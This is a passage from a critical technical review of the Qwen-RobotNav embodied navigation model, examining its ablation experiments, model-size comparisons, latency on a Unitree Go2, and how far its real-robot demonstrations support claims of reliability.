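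Lei and colleagues argue that general models become unreliable and inefficient when they must control many short movements. Their experiments don't include a version in which the planner picks each destination itself, as GPT-5.5 does in NavProbe. GPT-6 Astra's scores on R2R and RxR suggest that a general model may not need a separate navigator to reach the goal, although Astra was too slow and expensive for commercial robots.

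## Which design choices the controlled experiments isolate

RobotNav-8B beats NavFoM by 10.4 percentage points on R2R with several cameras, but this comparison can't show that task-adaptive token allocation is effective. RobotNav also has a different base model, different camera labels and more training data, any of which could account for some of the gap. The Qwen team nevertheless writes in the *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* that its route-following results "validate the effectiveness of task-adaptive token allocation".

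The Qwen team published three experiments in which it changed one design choice at a time and compared the scores to measure its effect. The experiments varied the amount of training data, the token budget and the temporal decay. The team also published results for two model sizes.

### More navigation data

The team trained versions of RobotNav on between 12.5% and 100% of its navigation data. Scores generally rose with more data, most clearly in route following and driving, and the gains on RxR were particularly large. Tracking improved quickly at first, then levelled off and fluctuated slightly. Tracking probably needs less data because following the only person in a building mostly requires keeping that person in view, while RxR's long instructions require the model to match many phrases to many places.

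The team concludes that covering a broader range of routes helps the model connect instructions with what the robot has seen. Whether the experiment supports this depends on how the team picked the smaller datasets, which it doesn't explain. The 1.49 million R2R samples come from only about 3,600 routes, so a random eighth of the samples would still include around 50 per route. If the team sampled this way, the experiment measured the benefit of more moments and wordings from the same routes, not of new places. Removing whole routes would have tested the conclusion better.

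Other things may have changed along with the amount of data. If each run went through its dataset the same number of times, the smaller runs got less training overall. The mix of data may also have shifted. If the team kept all 2.2 million image-text samples in every run, they outnumbered the roughly 1.7 million navigation samples in the smallest one.

Zhou and colleagues provide rougher evidence about new places. Their navigation model also starts from Qwen3-VL and predicts eight waypoints, but it learned from 19.28 million examples, including routes through many more buildings and attempts in which the robot had left the correct path. Without a planner, the 8B version succeeds on 76.9% of R2R routes and 82.4% of RxR routes, 4.8 and 5.9 points more than RobotNav-8B. Judging by its gains in a direct comparison, their new allocation rule explains less than half of each gap. The rest probably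 has another cause, most likely the training data.

### Token budget and temporal decay

Testing the memory settings required no retraining. The Qwen team ran RobotNav-4B on 500 R2R episodes in unseen buildings, changing one setting at a time:

| Setting changed | Setting held fixed | Success rate | Oracle success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget, from 2,048 to 4,608 | $\gamma$ = 2 | Rose from 70.8% to 74.6% | Rose from 78.9% to a peak of 82.7% at 3,584 |
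| $\gamma$, from 0.5 to 3.5 | Budget of 3,072 | Peaked at 72.5% at $\gamma$ = 3 | Rose from 78.8% to 82.6% |

If the robot keeps pictures of 16 moments from four cameras, the larger budget raises the average from 32 tokens per picture to 72, which is equivalent to going from about 180 pixels square to about 270.

The highest budget and both extreme values of $\gamma$ lie slightly outside the training ranges. The model still worked well at these settings, which supports the team's claim that it can handle values moderately outside those ranges.

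#### What 500 episodes can show

A success rate of 72% on 500 episodes has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.72 \times 0.28 / 500}$, or about 2 points. If each budget was tested on a separate set of 500 episodes, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.8 points, and the 3.8-point gain could easily be due to chance.

However, the team used the same episodes throughout, which makes the comparison more precise. A route that the robot completes at both budgets, or fails at both, adds nothing to the difference. Only episodes with a changed outcome count. The larger budget solved 19 more episodes in total, and this could have come about in different ways:

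| Failures that became successes | Successes that became failures | Standard error of the 3.8-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 10 | 1.2 points |
| 79 | 60 | 2.4 points |

The gain is probably real in the first case but could be luck in the second. The cases divide at roughly 90 changed episodes. The team doesn't report how many episodes changed, so outsiders can't tell which case applies.

The published scores of 72.5%, 78.9% and 82.7% also can't be exact shares of 500 episodes, because each episode is worth 0.2 percentage points. The team may have averaged several runs or left out a few episodes, and either would slightly change the error estimates.

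The gain from a larger budget is the most convincing result for success rate, because it is measured between the two ends of the range and sharper pictures should help a robot recognise landmarks. The peak at $\gamma$ = 3 means little. The drop after it was slight, and when several settings perform about equally well, one will come out on top by chance.

Raising $\gamma$ had a clearer effect on oracle success, which rose by 3.8 points. At $\gamma$ = 3.5, the robot came within 3 metres of the goal in 82.6% of episodes but stopped there in fewer than 72.5%. Sharper recent images seem to help the robot reach the goal more than they help it detect that it has arrived.

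#### Adjustable or fixed?

These results are in tension with the argument for an adjustable memory, which depends on route following needing older pictures than tracking does. The robot followed R2R routes best at $\gamma$ = 3, the strongest preference for recent pictures used in training. R2R's routes are fairly short, and a lower value might work better on the longer RxR routes. The team published no such tests for RxR, object search or tracking, so it hasn't shown that these tasks need different settings.

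The paper also didn't test whether adjustable settings beat a fixed strategy. It could have found the best single setting for all tasks, then measured how much the scores improved when each task had its own setting. It could also have compared a planner that changes the settings during a search with one that can't. A third useful comparison would be with a model trained with constant settings, since learning to handle every combination may reduce accuracy on the best one.

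### The 4B and 8B models

The Qwen team claims "favourable scaling from 2B to 8B parameters" in its report's abstract, but none of the report's tables contains a 2B result, so the published evidence compares only the 4B and 8B models. The table gives success rates in percent for tests with a known number of episodes. The standard errors assume that the two models' episodes are independent, and those for RxR also assume that the team used the 3,669 English episodes.

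| Test | 4B | 8B | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2R, panoramic | 69.5 | 72.1 | +2.6 | 1.5 |
| R2R, one camera | 66.9 | 65.7 | −1.2 | 1.6 |
| RxR, panoramic | 75.2 | 76.5 | +1.3 | 1.0 |
| RxR, one camera | 71.3 | 73.4 | +2.1 | 1.0 |
| Object search, MP3D | 52.2 | 48.8 | −3.4 | 1.5 |
| Object search, HM3D v2 | 75.6 | 71.2 | −4.4 | 2.0 |
| Object search, OVON unseen | 53.1 | 51.2 | −1.9 | 1.3 |
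| Tracking one person | 77.4 | 78.6 | +1.2 | 1.6 |

The larger model is generally better at following routes. It leads by 5.2 points on VLN-PE and by 5.3 points on VLNVerse's coarse instructions, but by only 1.1 points on the detailed ones. A stronger language model should help most when an instruction leaves more for the robot to work out. On single-camera R2R, the 4B model leads, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

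The smaller model finds the object more often in all five object-search tests, counting OVON's three splits separately, but the larger 8B model has the higher SPL in each. Perhaps the 8B model searches less of the building before it stops, which would explain both results, but the team doesn't break down how the searches ended.

In driving, the 4B model's 0.5-point lead on NAVSIM could be chance, while the 8B model stays on the road more often in AlpaSim.

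The team reports only one trained model of each size. Training the same model twice usually gives slightly different scores, and the standard errors above don't include that variation. On this evidence, the 8B model is a few points better than the 4B at following directions but may be worse at finding things.

### Do the tasks help one another?

The Qwen team also claims that training on all the tasks together gives RobotNav "a shared spatial-planning substrate that transfers across task families". One test would be to compare RobotNav with a version trained on a single task, such as following routes, but the team reports no such version.

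Amap's *ABot-N1* compares its joint model with a specialist for each of its five tasks, not just tracking. It calls the specialists "fine-tuned" but also describes them as working without multi-task data, so they probably started from the same general Qwen models as the joint model.

| Test (success rate, %) | Specialist | Joint model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2R | 68.3 | 70.9 | +2.6 |
| RxR | 70.9 | 73.9 | +3.0 |
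| Going to a point indoors | 90.4 | 95.4 | +5.0 |
| Going to a point outdoors | 92.0 | 92.9 | +0.9 |
| Finding the entrance of a named shop or business | 69.9 | 77.3 | +7.4 |
| Approaching an object already in view | 85.5 | 84.9 | −0.6 |
| Tracking one person | 87.0 | 90.1 | +3.1 |
| Tracking one person among lookalikes | 70.3 | 70.0 | −0.3 |

The gains from joint training are 2.63 points on R2R and 2.95 on RxR. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the RxR gain, but the outdoor gain amounts to only two episodes out of 225. Joint training also raised the share of episodes with a collision among lookalikes from 9.5% to 17.9%, which the success rates don't show.

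Finding entrances improved so much because the part of the model that steers the robot relied on what it had learned from going to a point, a skill both tasks share. Amap had no simulator for commercial streets when it built the training data, so this part learned nothing from the entrance task itself.

The joint model may also have benefited from more training. Amap used about 30 million samples across the five tasks, and the paper doesn't state that the specialists received as many. The gains therefore show that adding data from other tasks can help, but not that it helps more than adding data from the same task would.

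This is harder to apply to RobotNav because ABot-N1 has separate models for reasoning and steering, and driving a car is not one of its five tasks. RobotNav's training data includes 3.2 million driving samples, and the Qwen team reports no version trained without them, so it is unclear whether they help, hinder or have no effect on a robot's ability to find an object such as a fridge.

### Pictures, text and waypoints

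The Qwen team also gives no scores to support its claim that adding pictures and text to the training data "prevents the collapse" into reactive movement.

Xue and colleagues tested something similar in OmniNav, using OVON's unseen objects. Each row adds one component to the version above it:

| Version of OmniNav | Success (%) | SPL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs movement commands | 35.3 | 22.1 |
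| Outputs waypoints | 43.5 | 27.3 |
| Adds the slow planner and its map | 55.9 | 30.7 |
| Adds general pictures and text | 57.7 | 32.9 |
| Adds written reasoning | 59.2 | 33.2 |

Adding general pictures and text to the training data raised success by 1.8 points, with a standard error of about 1.3. This suggests a modest benefit, although the abstract of the OmniNav paper describes it as substantial. The experiment also only partly tests the Qwen team's claim, because the version without general data had still trained on questions and answers about indoor scenes as well as paths.

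Switching from movement commands to waypoints made a much larger difference, raising success by 8.2 points in this test, 9.7 on R2R and 9.5 on RxR. This supports RobotNav's use of waypoints, but OmniNav generates its waypoints by flow matching, which RobotNav doesn't use. OmniNav also added them in a second stage of training, and that extra training may account for some of the improvement.

Adding the planner and its map produced the largest gain, 12.4 points. RobotNav on its own has neither, which may be one reason it takes long routes when it searches.

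### Has anyone rerun the model?

Zhou and colleagues reran RobotNav-8B on 500 episodes from each of two object-search tests. It succeeded in 47.8% of episodes on MP3D and 72.4% on HM3D v2, compared with published scores of 48.8% and 71.2%. Both differences are smaller than the standard error of about 2 points.

This is reassuring, but it isn't an independent check, because four of the paper's authors, Gengze Zhou, Jiazhao Zhang, Zixing Lei and Xionghui Chen, are also core contributors to RobotNav. The rerun also doesn't cover the 4B model, which has the higher published scores on both tests.

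As of early December 2026, no independent group is known to have rerun the experiments, and the closed weights make doing so difficult. RobotNav's scores appear in other groups' papers, but this doesn't confirm them, because papers such as *ABot-N1* copy the scores from the Qwen team's report.

Reruns of other models show how far published scores can move. Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepInsight II*, tested three navigation models with downloadable weights at XPENG Robotics. They gave all three the same R2R episodes, one camera and a limit of 500 steps:

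| Model | Published success (%) | Rerun (%) |
|---|---|---|
| StreamVLN | 56.4 | 55.9 |
| RynnBrain-Nav | 58.6 | 57.3 |
| JanusVLN | 60.5 | 57.3 |

JanusVLN's lead over StreamVLN shrank from 4.1 points to 1.4, and its lead over RynnBrain-Nav disappeared. Li and colleagues suggest that small differences in software, image preparation and the handling of collisions or stops can change an early movement, after which the routes diverge. A drop as large as JanusVLN's would eliminate RobotNav-8B's 2.6-point lead over OmniNav on R2R.

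## Demonstrations and speed on real robots

The Qwen team also ran RobotNav on physical robots, of which it names only the Unitree Go2, a robot dog. The team measured how quickly the model could steer the Go2 and described several successful trips, but published no success rate.

### A remote server or a computer on the robot

The team ran the 4B model in two ways. In one, the robot compresses its camera images and sends them with the command to a remote server, which returns a path. In the other, the model runs on the robot itself, using a Jetson Thor, an NVIDIA computer for robots. To make the model fast enough, the team stored its parameters as 8-bit numbers and used NVIDIA's TensorRT software.

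The *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* gives average delays of 196 milliseconds for the server, including the network, and 204 milliseconds for the onboard computer. Both allow about five decisions a second. A robot walking at 1 m/s moves about 20 cm during either delay.

The robot may travel twice that distance before it reacts. Suppose it takes a new picture only when the current path is ready, and someone steps in front of it just after it has taken one. The person first appears in the next picture, 0.2 seconds later, and the path that avoids them is ready 0.2 seconds after that. By then the robot has walked about 40 cm, and it still has to brake.

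The onboard computer was slightly slower on average than the server, but it can still be safer because its delays varied less and the server's occasionally spiked. The team doesn't give the size of the spikes in its text, but an invented example shows why they matter. If 95 of 100 calls take 150 milliseconds and the other five take 1,070, the average is still only 196 milliseconds, but during each slow call the robot walks more than a metre on an outdated path. A robot following a person from 1 metre behind could walk into them if they stopped at that moment, unless separate software made it brake. If the connection failed altogether, the robot would receive no new path.

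A server can run larger models, but the team doesn't report the delay for the 8B version. The 8-bit version on the robot may be slightly less accurate than the original, but the team reports no navigation scores for it.

The large model in Mistral's *Robostral Navigate* makes a decision only every two seconds, during which a robot moving at 1 m/s covers 2 metres. A much smaller network updates the path ten times a second, and a controller adjusts the motors a hundred times a second. The small network receives both the picture the large model used and the current one, so it can correct for how far the robot has moved in between. RobotNav has no such network, so it has to respond to new obstacles itself.

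### Through an exhibition hall and back

In the longest walk with a published distance, the Go2 went 21.78 metres through an exhibition hall, from a living-room area to a medical room. It received only a spoken-style command, with no coordinates or picture of the goal. According to the team, the robot used furniture, doorways and signs as landmarks.

This shows that a model trained mostly in simulators can follow a long instruction on a walking robot with real cameras. The team calls the hall highly unlike the training data. Its mixture of rooms was unusual, but living rooms are common in the scanned homes RobotNav trained on. In the report's acknowledgements, the team thanks the National Pilot Base for Embodied Intelligence Applications for the test environment, so the hall may have been a site prepared for robots.

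The team then told the robot to go back in reverse. It walked backwards along the whole route and stopped close to where it started, although the team doesn't say how close. RobotNav's output format allows this because its waypoints can lie behind the robot. The published examples of movement commands in its training data cover going forward and turning, but not walking backwards.

The team takes the return as evidence that RobotNav remembered the landmarks and used them to find its way. That is possible, and walking backwards would have helped, because the front camera sees the same views in reverse order. But a program could also have recorded the robot's movements and reversed them without using the cameras. Moving the robot a metre to one side before the return, or blocking part of the route, would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

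### Commands in an apartment

The second set of demonstrations has four examples in an apartment, where the robot moved between the bedroom, living room and bathroom. The team describes two in detail. In one, the robot had to stop at the nightstand on the left side of the bed. In the other, it had to turn around before leaving for the living room, and it did so instead of taking the direct way out.

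The second example is better evidence that the robot followed the wording, since a robot that just headed for the living room would have skipped the turn. The nightstand example is less convincing because, if there was a nightstand on each side of the bed, a robot that ignored the word "left" would still have chosen correctly half the time. Repeating the command with "right" would have shown whether the word made a difference.

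The team concludes that RobotNav provides "reliable and precise" control through language in complex indoor spaces. The four examples can support "precise" for those trips, but they don't establish "reliable", which depends on how often the robot succeeds.

### Looking for a green umbrella

The third demonstration also used the planner. A user thought they had left a green umbrella at a branch of Cotti Coffee and asked the robot to check, and to note anything interesting on the way. The robot crossed a corridor and passed an Alibaba logo, which the planner saved in its notebook and used to work out where the robot was. The robot then found the coffee shop and reported that a green umbrella appeared to be there.

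Of the three demonstrations, only this one required the system to break a request into a series of smaller tasks and remember what it had learned. It is weaker evidence about RobotNav's own memory, because the planner kept the notes. According to one caption, the system decided to turn right "based on the map", but the team doesn't say whether the robot had a map of the building beforehand. If it did, the errand was easier than finding a coffee shop in an unknown building.

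The "yes" was also easier to establish than a "no" would have been, since one clear view of the umbrella is enough to confirm that it's there, but ruling it out takes more. The team doesn't report repeating the errand with the umbrella removed. The reply shown in the report mentions only the umbrella, although the user had also asked about other things along the way.

The mislaid suitcase that Li Jia mentions was also a demonstration with a Go2, but he doesn't say how many attempts it took.

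### Why successful examples don't give a success rate

The Qwen team doesn't report the number of attempts, successes, collisions or human interventions for any of these demonstrations. It also didn't run another navigation system on the same routes.

The Qwen team calls its four apartment examples "representative". They show that the robot can complete the tasks, but readers can't tell how often it succeeds without knowing the number of attempts. A robot that succeeds half the time has only a 6% chance of completing four tasks in a row, but if its developers film ten attempts, they have an 83% chance of getting at least four successes to publish. Nothing suggests that the Qwen team hid failures, but the same four examples could come from a robot that succeeds 50% of the time or one that succeeds 95% of the time.

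Lei and colleagues came closest to measuring a success rate when they gave a Go2 robot six questions to answer. They scored the whole system's answers, not whether RobotNav followed its route. Alibaba's pilot customers had published no known results by early December 2026.

### Later tests that counted attempts

Feng and colleagues ran a more informative test. They tested three models on 20 instructions in a meeting room, a laboratory, a hall, outdoors and across several areas, running each instruction five times per model. The routes averaged 24.55 metres, slightly longer than RobotNav's walk through the exhibition hall. The robot had to stop by itself within 1.5 metres of the goal. An attempt counted as a failure if an operator took over or pressed the emergency stop to prevent an accident. The researchers repeated an attempt only if they could confirm from the logs that there had been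 a hardware fault unrelated to navigation.

Their own model, TAMP-Nav, succeeded in 60% of attempts. *NavRSI* (Dai, Lian and colleagues, 2026) tested a different system on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with one camera on its head. A general language model steers the robot through software that another model has repeatedly rewritten after studying failed attempts. The system succeeded in 48 of 100 attempts, four for each of 25 instructions.

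| System | Simulated R2R routes (%) | Real robot (%) | Real-robot test by |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMP-Nav | 66.2 | 60 | Feng and colleagues |
| DualVLN | 64.3 | 53 | Feng and colleagues |
| StreamVLN | 56.9 | 49 | Feng and colleagues |
| NavRSI | 85.6 | 48 | Dai and colleagues |
| NavGPT-3 | 81.5 | 36 | Dai and colleagues |

All five systems did worse on real robots than in the simulator. The size of the drop depends partly on the tests, since the real routes were different and Feng and colleagues set a stricter stopping distance. NavGPT-3 may also have been at a disadvantage, because it used several cameras and depth measurements in the simulator.

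Within each test, the systems finished in the same order as on R2R. The differences between them are uncertain, because a gap between two scores from 100 attempts each has a standard error of about 7 points. The order did not hold across the two tests. NavRSI scored 19 points higher than TAMP-Nav in the simulator but 12 points lower in its real-robot test, which used different routes and a different robot. RobotNav's simulator scores therefore can't be converted into a success rate for the Go2.

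Success rates also vary by location, so a demonstration in one place can be a poor guide to performance in another. *InsightMap* (2026) reports tests on a Go2 in a hallway, a laboratory and an office, with 20 attempts in each. An attempt counted as a success if the robot got within 2 metres of the goal. The InsightMap system succeeded in 95% of attempts in the hallway, 90% in the laboratory and 65% in the office. With the same instructions, NaVILA, an older model for legged robots, succeeded in 75%, 70% and 20%.

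Mistral ran Robostral Navigate on two different robots, the Galaxea R1 and the smaller, wheeled Hiwonder JetAuto. Both used the same weights for the large model and the path network, and only the low-level controller changed. To prepare the model for different robots, Mistral varied the simulated robot's height from 0.4 to 1.8 metres and its radius from 15 to 45 cm during training. These tests are better evidence than RobotNav's that one model can steer different robots, but Mistral gives no success rates either.

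The Qwen team's abstract claims "strong zero-shot generalisation to real-world robots across diverse environments". *NaviScale* (2026), from another team, reports more data but makes a more cautious claim. It describes 32 object searches with a JetAuto robot at two indoor sites, where the new method succeeded more often than the comparison method. Its developers conclude only that the results establish "deployment feasibility", and that testing robustness would take more places and more robots.

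### A robot's first day in a new home

*Deploying Foundation Models for Embodied Navigation* (Dorbala and Manocha, 2026) examines a problem that RobotNav's demonstrations don't cover. People move their belongings around, so a mug may be in the kitchen in the morning and the living room in the afternoon. A newly arrived robot doesn't know these habits.

The researchers built a simulation of their laboratory in which objects moved between rooms, and trained a model to predict where each object would be at a given time. They then gave these predictions to a language model that guided a Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot, through the real laboratory:

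| How the objects moved | Success without habit data (%) | Success with habit data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 37.5 | 50.0 |
| Between fixed rooms, by varying paths | 45.0 | 65.0 |
| On a fixed routine | 57.5 | 80.0 |

The habit data helped most with fixed routines, where the gain was 22.5 points, compared with 12.5 points for random movement. The researchers say they averaged the results over 50 episodes, so the smaller gain could easily be due to chance, though the larger one is less likely to be. For the umbrella errand, the user had already told RobotNav's planner where to look. Habit data would be more useful if the owner didn't know where the umbrella was.

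Dorbala and Manocha also argue that many robots can't carry enough computing power for a large model, and that smaller models usually perform far worse. RobotNav-4B makes five decisions a second on a Jetson Thor, which shows that a fairly small model can steer a robot without a server. The result doesn't show whether cheaper robots with weaker computers could do the same.

The pair propose judging robots by "day-one unboxing", the tasks a robot must be able to do as soon as its owner takes it out of the box. RobotNav's walk in the exhibition hall resembles such a test because the hall was new to it. A full test would require fixing the list of tasks in advance, trying them in many unfamiliar homes and counting every failure.
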